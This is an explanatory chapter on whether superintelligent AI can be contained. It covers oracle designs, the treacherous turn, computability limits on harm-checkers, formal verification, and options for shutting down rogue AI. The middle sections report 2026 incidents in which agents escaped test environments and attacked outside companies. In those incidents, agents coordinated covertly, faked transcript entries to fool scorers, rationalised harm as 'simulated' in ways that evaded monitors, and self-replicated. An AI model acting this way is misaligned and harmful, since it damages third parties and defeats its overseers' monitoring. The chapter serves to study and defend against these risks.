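A system can affect the world without controlling it, as a thermometer affects what people wear. The danger depends on how much freedom the system has in choosing its answers and on what people can check before acting on them.

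Suppose operators ask a sealed superintelligence for a drug. Chemists often estimate that there are around 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, so naming one gives the system as much choice as answering 200 yes-or-no questions. People would test the molecule before using it, but clinical trials are designed to catch honest mistakes. They last a limited time and look for particular harms. A molecule that did damage only after ten years, or only in combination with some common chemical, might pass. Operators could reduce the risk by asking the system to pick from a thousand drugs already in use, which is equivalent to only about ten yes-or-no questions, but then it could not give them a new drug.

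A mathematical proof is easier to trust. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, goes through a formal proof step by step, and its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Bostrom suggested using untrustworthy oracles in this way, for answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. Some gaps remain:

- The formal statement may not mean what people think it means.
- The checker may have a bug, and the proof is an input written by something very good at finding bugs.
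- A theorem usually has many valid proofs, so the system could hide a message in its choice among them.

Operators could close the last gap by never reading the proof. A separate machine would check the proof, report at a fixed time whether it is valid, and then delete it. People would learn only that the theorem is true. The system could still withhold a proof, but the operators would be no worse off than before they asked.

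Used like this, machine-checkable answers avoid most of the dilemma. An answer still changes the world, but only in ways that people could consider when they chose the question. They would have to choose carefully, because a valid proof that a common cipher is easy to break would do harm even if the checker were completely trustworthy. The method also works only where people can state exactly what they want. They can do this for theorems and some properties of software, although no general test can certify every program. Nobody has a formal definition of a safe drug or a wise policy. A superintelligence restricted to proofs would be valuable, but it could do very little of what its developers want.

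### Good behaviour during testing

Operators might instead watch a sealed system for a long time and loosen the restrictions as it earned their trust. This could fail, as Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence*, because a system with bad goals that understands its situation has a reason to behave well while people can still correct it, and to stop once they can't. He called this change in behaviour the treacherous turn. A safe system and a patient unsafe one would both behave well during testing, so operators couldn't use good behaviour to tell them apart.

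Bayes' rule shows how much a passed test is worth:

odds that the system is unsafe, after a pass = odds before × P(pass | unsafe) / P(pass | safe).

Suppose the operators initially put the chance that the system is unsafe at 20%, and a safe system always passes its tests. If an unsafe system would fail half of the tests, ten passes in a row lower the estimate to about 0.02%. If it would fail one test in a hundred, ten passes lower the estimate to 18%, and a hundred lower it to 8%. If it would never fail, the estimate stays at 20% no matter how many tests the system passes.

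Developers can reasonably hope that no system will become a perfect deceiver overnight, and that they will catch some of the earlier, clumsier systems that try to deceive them. They can examine a model's written reasoning and internal activity as well as its behaviour. But the hope depends on what they do after catching a deceptive system. If they simply train against whatever they detect, they may be left with the deception that they can't detect.

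A system must be able to recognise tests to behave well only when tested, and current models often can. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), found that leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people did.

In 2026 Anthropic simulated a test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computers, to see what other models would do. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the simulated runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%, and in every case they first stated that the environment was simulated. Because these two models had correctly identified the simulation, the experiment can't show how they would have acted if the computers had been real.

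These models behaved worse when they suspected a test, on the grounds that nothing was at stake. The usual worry is that a model will behave better. In both cases, developers learn less about how the model behaves outside the test.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents left an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The nonprofit evaluator METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

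OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another, but they could install software from an internal server. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

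They held these discussions on the software server, where stuck agents had found they could leave messages. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took four private code repositories and some internal data. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the hidden data, but believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

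Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One had written that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused and left, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in.

About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked entries, in which an agent made one command look like another. The trials were small, and the agents' written reasoning was always about deceiving the scorer, never people. But METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts and could not rule out that it had missed better fakes.

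The timeline, mostly from OpenAI's technical report, shows how long the company took to understand what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another during training, then reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software server | Staff on call investigated an alert and advised that there was no need to stop the test |
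| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Security staff secured and rebuilt it, erasing the messages, and testing resumed |
| 8 July | Started a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access, and announced a breach on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the breach |

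The agents had been on the internet for eleven days when OpenAI stopped them, having discovered them through an alert about its own network. The leaders who handled the failure in early July didn't know about the message board or grasp its importance. OpenAI later found that its monitors of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if they had been running on these tests.

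Erasing the messages did not help for long. Agents had a new board within about a day of the restart. On 19 July, agents running a different model found and used access keys that earlier agents had left behind. A common suggestion for oracles is to reset the system after every answer so that it can't carry out a long plan, but this incident suggests that a reset works only if the system has nowhere to leave notes for its successors.

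OpenAI shut down the model family mainly responsible and locked away its weights. It cut the software server off from the test environment, began building more isolated environments, and required monitoring of written reasoning in tests and training where models this capable use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

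### Anthropic's incidents

In four incidents, Anthropic told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so the model did not have to break out. An outside partner had built all of the tests, which were again exercises in attacking software.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. A third model stopped when it detected that it was connected to the real internet, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on.

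Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value, then concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

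Anthropic found the incidents by searching old transcripts. It reported three cases in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a batch that contained a fourth case, from January. A scan of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

The company also tried its newer monitors on the old transcripts. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. This is a small, real version of Yudkowsky's game, with a machine as the gatekeeper. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Anthropic describes one such classifier in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It stops a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly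 gets internet access, ends the task and alerts a person.

More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic flaw, got around paywalls and access limits, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and their impact minimal.

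On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up sighting through a police tip form on a web page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the submission in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). *Anthropic* (2026), a report by the news site Bot Mutiny, explains that the company then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

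### From these agents to a superintelligence

These incidents are strong evidence that isolation, as leading companies practised it in 2026, could fail against systems well short of superintelligence. A far more capable system could presumably do whatever these agents did, and faster. It would not need to be hostile. These agents got out because escaping seemed useful for a task. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise.

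How well careful isolation would work is harder to judge from these incidents. OpenAI had deliberately connected its test machines to a server that could reach the internet, and had left its best monitors off. Anthropic's four incidents began with a connection that should not have existed. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests run inside its own containment software and found no case of a model breaking through to off-limits outside resources. Running the agents on machines with no network connection would have blocked every route they took in these incidents.

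But OpenAI's agents needed the connection to install software, and OpenAI writes that its controls "balanced security and utility". The oracle's dilemma therefore applies to network connections as well as answers, and a company under commercial pressure will find it hard to keep a valuable system disconnected. If it succeeds, the system could still get out through its answers and the people who read them, and none of the 2026 incidents tested those routes against anything like a superintelligence.

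The agents were also easy to investigate once somebody looked, because they planned in readable text, left tens of thousands of messages and crashed the server they depended on. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the outside investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, since the attack has led to better monitoring. But a more capable system could leave fewer traces, and a year without known incidents would then be weak evidence that the isolation was working.

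## What computability theory proves about containment

Good behaviour in a test doesn't show how a system will behave later. A proof about the system's code would be much better evidence because it could cover everything the system will ever do. In the 2021 journal version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general procedure can separate harmful programs from harmless ones. They based this on a 1936 theorem about programs that never stop.

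### The halting problem

Most programs eventually stop, but some run forever. People can often tell which by reading the code, but not always. For example, suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It will run forever if Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is true, but nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Pérez-Acle (2026) uses a similar example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* and notes that there is no known exception to the conjecture below 4 × 10¹⁸.

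The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. In modern terms, suppose that a perfect predictor existed. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses the predictor to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. Contrary then does the opposite of what was predicted, running forever if the prediction is that the program stops and stopping if the prediction is that it runs forever. If Contrary is given its own code, the prediction is wrong either way, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

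Many programs are still predictable. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no method can also recognise every program that never stops.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues start from a best case, in which people have sealed a superintelligence in perfectly and only need to decide whether it is safe to release. They imagine a program, Harm(R, D), that returns whether running program R on input D would harm people. For a superintelligence, D is the state of the world. A second program, Control, uses this result to block R if it would cause harm and let it run otherwise.

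The proof that no such checker can exist has five steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. T can't hurt anyone by itself, because it runs in isolation. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops.
5. No program can always reveal that, so no program can be a perfect harm-checker.

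For instance, if T searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, HaltHarm is harmless only if the conjecture is true. A perfect checker would therefore have to settle the conjecture to determine whether HaltHarm is harmless.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program a computer can run, and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

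They add that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". This follows from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It implies that no procedure can always decide whether a program has a given property of what programs do, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it. Properties of the code itself, such as its length, are easy to check. The proof can again use a program that first runs T and then, if T finishes, behaves like a superintelligence.

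This second result matters less than it seems, because examiners don't need a procedure that works for every program. They could give one system a fixed set of problems and a deadline. The definition by Genewein and colleagues, which compares a machine with thousands of experts over ten years, describes a test of this kind. A system might fail the test on purpose, but that problem doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

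### Why the theorem is weaker than the title

The proof doesn't depend on intelligence. HaltHarm could be a few lines long, and an ordinary laptop can also run any program if it has enough memory. The same argument shows that no checker can be right about every phone app. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this. They write that nobody can prove that opening an app won't lead to nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that people could be as confident in practice about a superintelligence, whose behaviour would be harder to predict because it learns and adapts. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

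The title also depends on an unusual definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Operators who never let the machine act would keep everyone safe, but by this definition they would not have contained it. The theorem therefore rules out a checker that blocks every harmful program and no harmless one. It doesn't show that isolation must fail, and step 3 of the proof assumes that a program running in isolation can't hurt anyone. In the abstract of the 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues called "such containment" impossible in principle. They changed the phrase to "total containment" in the 2021 version, which is closer to what the proof supports.

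The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The best known five-state machine runs for 47,176,870 steps, and when they wrote, nobody had proved whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever stop. In 2024 the online collaboration bbchallenge settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. No single method works for machines of every size, but people can keep finding new methods for the cases they care about.

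A defender of the title could answer that a superintelligence is not a particular program in the relevant sense, because it can run any program. The halting problem applies in full even to one fixed machine of this kind, since no checker can be right about every input it might receive or every program it might write. Operators could still require each program the system writes to pass a second kind of checker, which rejects whatever it can't prove safe.

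### Cautious checkers, and limits on time and memory

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that in the best case people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But those errors can all be false alarms, because a checker that approves only programs it has proved safe will reject some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one.

Pérez-Acle worked out what such a checker can achieve when an AI submits programs that must never perform one forbidden operation, such as opening a safe. Running a program for long enough will reveal any violation, but no method can clear every safe program. The checker doesn't have to clear them all, though. It only needs a list it can check that includes every program it is obliged to admit and none that it must refuse. Linux already works this way when it accepts small extensions to its core. Its eBPF verifier admits those it can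 prove safe and rejects the rest.

Any checker of this kind fails to approve some harmless programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. The program searches for the checker's proof that the program is harmless, and opens the safe if it finds that proof. A reliable checker can't approve this program, because the program would then find the proof and open the safe. The search therefore never succeeds and the safe stays shut, so the program is harmless even though the checker can't approve it. The program is only slightly longer than the checker, and if the checker is made longer, the same method produces another harmless program that it can't approve.

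If a program's time or memory is limited, a checker can in principle determine whether it will ever break a given rule. If programs may run for at most an hour, the checker can watch each one run for an hour in a sealed environment. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, and if it repeats a state before breaking the rule, it never will break it. But Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right must, on some programs, work for about as long as the limit allows. Even 300 bits of memory give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the finite size of real computers does little to make perfect checking practical.

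Programs that are hard to check are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% broke the rule. Half of those broke it within about six steps, and a 128-step test caught them all. A superintelligence could write hard-to-check programs on purpose, which would be a serious problem for a checker that relies on short tests or a trained model's judgement. If the checker demands proof, a hostile programmer could at most get harmless programs rejected, provided that the rule covers what people want to prevent.

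### Running only systems that people can prove safe

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets an exact description of what it should do. Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed it because, they wrote, it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. They wrote that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would instead need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

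Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give the main reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They agree that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers could instead build an AI from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, so that the guarantee comes from the design. Developers could also require the AI always to finish in a finite number of steps. Such operations are hard to find. Sending a message and ordering a chemical may each be harmless alone but dangerous together, so the proof would have to cover combinations of operations too.

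Verification has advanced a long way since 2021. Experts had already verified some substantial programs by then, such as CompCert, a C compiler from 2005 cited in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), but the work took them years. AI now does much of it. Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). When a model gets a proof wrong, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again, as Kleppmann notes in *Prediction* (2025).

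In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied this to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's task was to prove that 239 of these test programs would exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs it found along the way. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reported that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

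These were ordinary libraries that people already used, so verification is no longer limited to things like train scheduling. But a proof that a superintelligence is safe would have to cover far more than these proofs do.

| | The 123 libraries | A released superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What people want to prove | The program exits without a crash, memory error or failed internal check | Running the system harms nobody |
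| Where the exact definition comes from | Tests that programmers had already written | Nobody has one |
| Inputs | Anything under 64 megabytes | Whatever the world presents |
| Surroundings | A mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux | People, institutions and other AIs |
| What the proof has to analyse | Code that programmers designed | Billions or trillions of numbers set by training, and any software the system writes |

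Even for the libraries, the proofs don't rule out other bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specification, or stating exactly what to prove. People get this wrong even in mathematics, where statements are precise. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem the accompanying paper claimed.

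"Harm to humans" is much harder to state. A new drug may save thousands of people and injure a few, and a better factory may put another town out of work. A definition would have to cover such cases, and applying it would require tracing an action's effects through the whole world. Alfonseca and colleagues skip this problem by treating harm as a ready-made operation in the program, and Pérez-Acle acknowledges that a forbidden operation is "not a model of harm". Their theorems would hold even if someone had solved the problem, but without a definition of harm, a cautious checker has no property to prove.

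Trained networks are also hard to verify for reasons that have little to do with halting. A language model performs a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each word, so it always stops if the length of its answers is capped. Claude could probably prove that the software running the model never crashes, but that wouldn't show whether the model's advice is honest. Nobody wrote the 123 libraries with proofs in mind either, but programmers had divided them into parts with definite jobs, so a proof can deal with one part at a time. Training doesn't divide a network into labelled parts, and engineers have no exact statement of what each part is supposed to do.

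An alternative is to verify the container instead of the system inside it. Proofcraft (2026) announced in August that it had completed the proof that seL4, a small operating-system core, keeps applications isolated from one another on a common type of processor. Such a proof works for any application, however intelligent, because it doesn't depend on the application's goals. But it relies on a list of assumptions, and it can't cover the people who read the output.

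Running only provably safe systems is therefore a realistic policy for software whose job people can state exactly, which could include much of the software a superintelligence writes. The policy doesn't yet offer a way to release the superintelligence itself as a general assistant or researcher, because nobody can state the theorem such a system would have to satisfy.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

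Yampolskiy goes further than the computability theorem. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he draws on several fields to argue that people can't fully control advanced AI and can at best hope for "Safer AI" that is never completely safe. He considers this inadequate when human survival is at stake. He also puts the burden of proof on those who want to build such systems. He writes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before committing resources to it, and that nobody has shown that the control problem is solvable.

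This is a persuasive reason for caution, but the lack of a proof that people can control AI doesn't prove that they can't. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's objection that calling a friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky also noticed that people use "impossible" both for what they have proved can't happen and for what they see no way to do. Yampolskiy aims for proof, but the results from computability theory supply it only for perfect general checkers, which leaves open most of the ways people might control a system.

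Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there would also work for simpler systems. But even if people can't control a self-improving superintelligence, they may still be able to control one that doesn't change itself, and Yampolskiy accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable. He answers that technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, which is a prediction about what developers will do.

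The remaining dispute is over how much safety is enough. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, Tamlyn Hunt took up Yampolskiy's case and argued that probable safety is unacceptable because a superintelligence would exploit any hole. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough". Yampolskiy was more moderate than Hunt and thought safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%.

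Leike is right that perfection is the wrong standard, since no engineer meets it, but "good enough" could be very demanding. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful action in every million actions, and its errors are independent. If the system takes a million actions a day, the chance of at least one wrong approval on the first day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. To keep the chance below 1% over a billion actions, the error rate would have to be about one in a hundred billion. A hostile superintelligence would also search for errors instead of meeting them at random, so an error rate measured in ordinary use would understate the risk. A wrong approval matters less if people can still stop the system and repair the damage.

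## Whether copies that have spread could be shut down

If a hostile system escaped and spread to many machines in several countries, no single switch would stop it. But people would still own the machines, the cables connecting them and the power stations, so in principle they could turn off any computer in the world. It would be hard to find the right ones in time and to live without them afterwards.

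### Revoking access and cutting the power

The mildest measure is to withdraw access. A developer can stop every copy on its own servers, and a cloud company can close a rented account. Scribner reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that President Trump has said we "always have something to stop them". Scroxton reports in *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* (2026) that two US congressmen introduced a bill in July 2026 that would let the federal government shut down rogue AI models in an emergency. Frazier objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it is still unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off, and when its use would be justified.

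Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* that refineries and chemical plants already have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Operators know what they have to stop because a plant stays in one place, whereas copies of a model may be on machines whose owners don't know the copies are there.

If nobody can revoke the system's access, the next option is to cut the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly and lawfully. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. Even then, officials would have to locate the machines, and many data centres have their own generators. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost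 grid power. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, which could take longer than the emergency allowed.

Most of these obstacles disappear if the operator cooperates, since it can switch off its own servers and generators. Governments could also prepare for an operator that doesn't cooperate. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

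### Disconnecting the internet

Local measures might come too late against a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, considers this scenario. It covers only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might take alone and at short notice. One is to shut down the internet, so that the copies could neither spread further nor coordinate.

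Nobody runs the internet from a central point. Its networks constantly exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach, and if all the large backbone networks withdrew their announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all the companies that run those networks, and most are probably outside the United States. A very capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

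Vermeer thinks the domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, may be an easier target. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers went down, most look-ups would probably fail after about a day, once the copies of their records on other machines had expired. People use names because numbers are hard to remember, but a rogue AI could avoid the problem by using the numerical addresses directly.

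Engineers could also disconnect the internet's physical equipment. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellite links, connections within countries and the private networks of large companies would remain. Vermeer believes a complete physical disconnection could not be completed quickly enough to be useful.

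Even a successful shutdown of the internet would not delete any copies. People would have to find and remove them while going without the internet, which they use to run financial systems, public safety and much of industry.

### Nuclear pulses and hostile software

A more drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. The field can reach 50,000 volts per metre. That would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could be enough to destroy small components connected to it.

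The pulse is strong over only a small part of the area it affects. To produce the highest fields on the ground, a warhead generally has to explode at an altitude below 100 kilometres. The pulse may then affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The military would also have to wait for the atmosphere to recover after each detonation, and how long that takes is unknown.

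Nobody knows how much equipment the electromagnetic pulses would destroy, and the only way to find out would be to set one off. A metal-sided building with no windows reduces the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings. Power grids are more exposed because long wires pick up more energy, so an attack might cut off the AI's electricity even if its chips survived, but people would lose power too. If the AI recovered from backups or had shielded robots, people would have wrecked the equipment they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

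Vermeer's remaining option is to use other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and waste their computing power, so that the rogue AI couldn't use it. A hunter-killer AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to make do with machines it had broken into. But the hunter-killer would need considerable independence to win, and restrictions that kept it under control might also make it lose. A hunter-killer that could reliably defeat a superintelligence would itself be close to superintelligent, so controlling it would pose the same problem.

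Vermeer reaches three conclusions:

- Existing technical tools are unlikely to be an effective answer to a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. Counter-AI software looks relatively more promising but is highly speculative.
- Governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because sudden action by one country is risky and probably insufficient.
- Since there may be no cure, prevention is imperative.

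These conclusions apply to one country acting without preparation. Several governments that had agreed in advance on which data centres and networks to disconnect would have better options than nuclear weapons.

### Working out who is attacking

A government has to know what it is fighting before it chooses any of these measures. RAND examined this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). It ran four two-hour sessions with 50 people in all, about a third of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council.

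In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

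In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems worldwide. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted to shut down only the infected machines, but thought the government's ability to do so was poor. In one session, participants pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications needed to organise a response. Some suggested asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy machines needed for the recovery.

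RAND wrote the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence that such an attack is likely, but it gives a good reason to prepare measures that make sense whoever the attacker is. Participants suggested, for example, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted to set up, in advance, a back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI.

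### What a large system needs

The best reason to expect shutdown to work is that powerful AI depends on scarce equipment. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the numbers set in training, and models of that size have to run in data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of electrical capacity for computing, about the average electricity use of 750,000 American homes. Nobody could hide such a site, and its owner could switch it off.

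Large models are also hard to move. A security expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026) thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't currently feasibly replicate itself because it needs too many resources. A 5-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 11 hours, and a company that monitors its network might well notice the transfer.

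The copies would also depend on human upkeep, because data centres need technicians and spare parts, and power stations need fuel. Vermeer's scenario assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which no current system can do. Until robots can run the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories, a hostile system that killed or disabled most people would soon run out of working hardware. It would therefore have a reason to keep people alive and working, and those people could stop working for it.

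Closing the largest sites would not eliminate a rogue AI, because running a single copy takes far less hardware than training models and serving millions of users. One copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of roughly twenty to thirty top-end AI chips. These use tens of kilowatts, a tiny fraction of what Colossus 2 can supply, and a great many companies and universities have that much equipment. The closures would still leave the AI with fewer copies and less computing time for reasoning, which could matter a lot in a contest with people who still had data centres.

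### Copies that current models can make

AI systems well below superintelligence can already copy themselves in tests. In 2025, *RepliBench* concluded that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, because they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that models had broken into other computers and set up working copies of themselves there, and that copies had gone on to do the same. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%, up from 6% for Opus 4 and 0% for GPT-5, both from 2025. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, matched GPT-5.4.

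In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman predicted in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that within months, small models might be able to spread across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. They got a model with 26 billion parameters to run across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. In a separate test, the open model GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but not the whole sequence. If they keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year.

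Critics think the test was too easy. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the researchers had engineered it to succeed. The Dispute Index explains in *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) that the devices required no login, and that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Zhou and Freeman themselves treat the result as an upper limit on real-world success. The TV boxes were also slow, producing 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, which is fewer than 20 words a minute.

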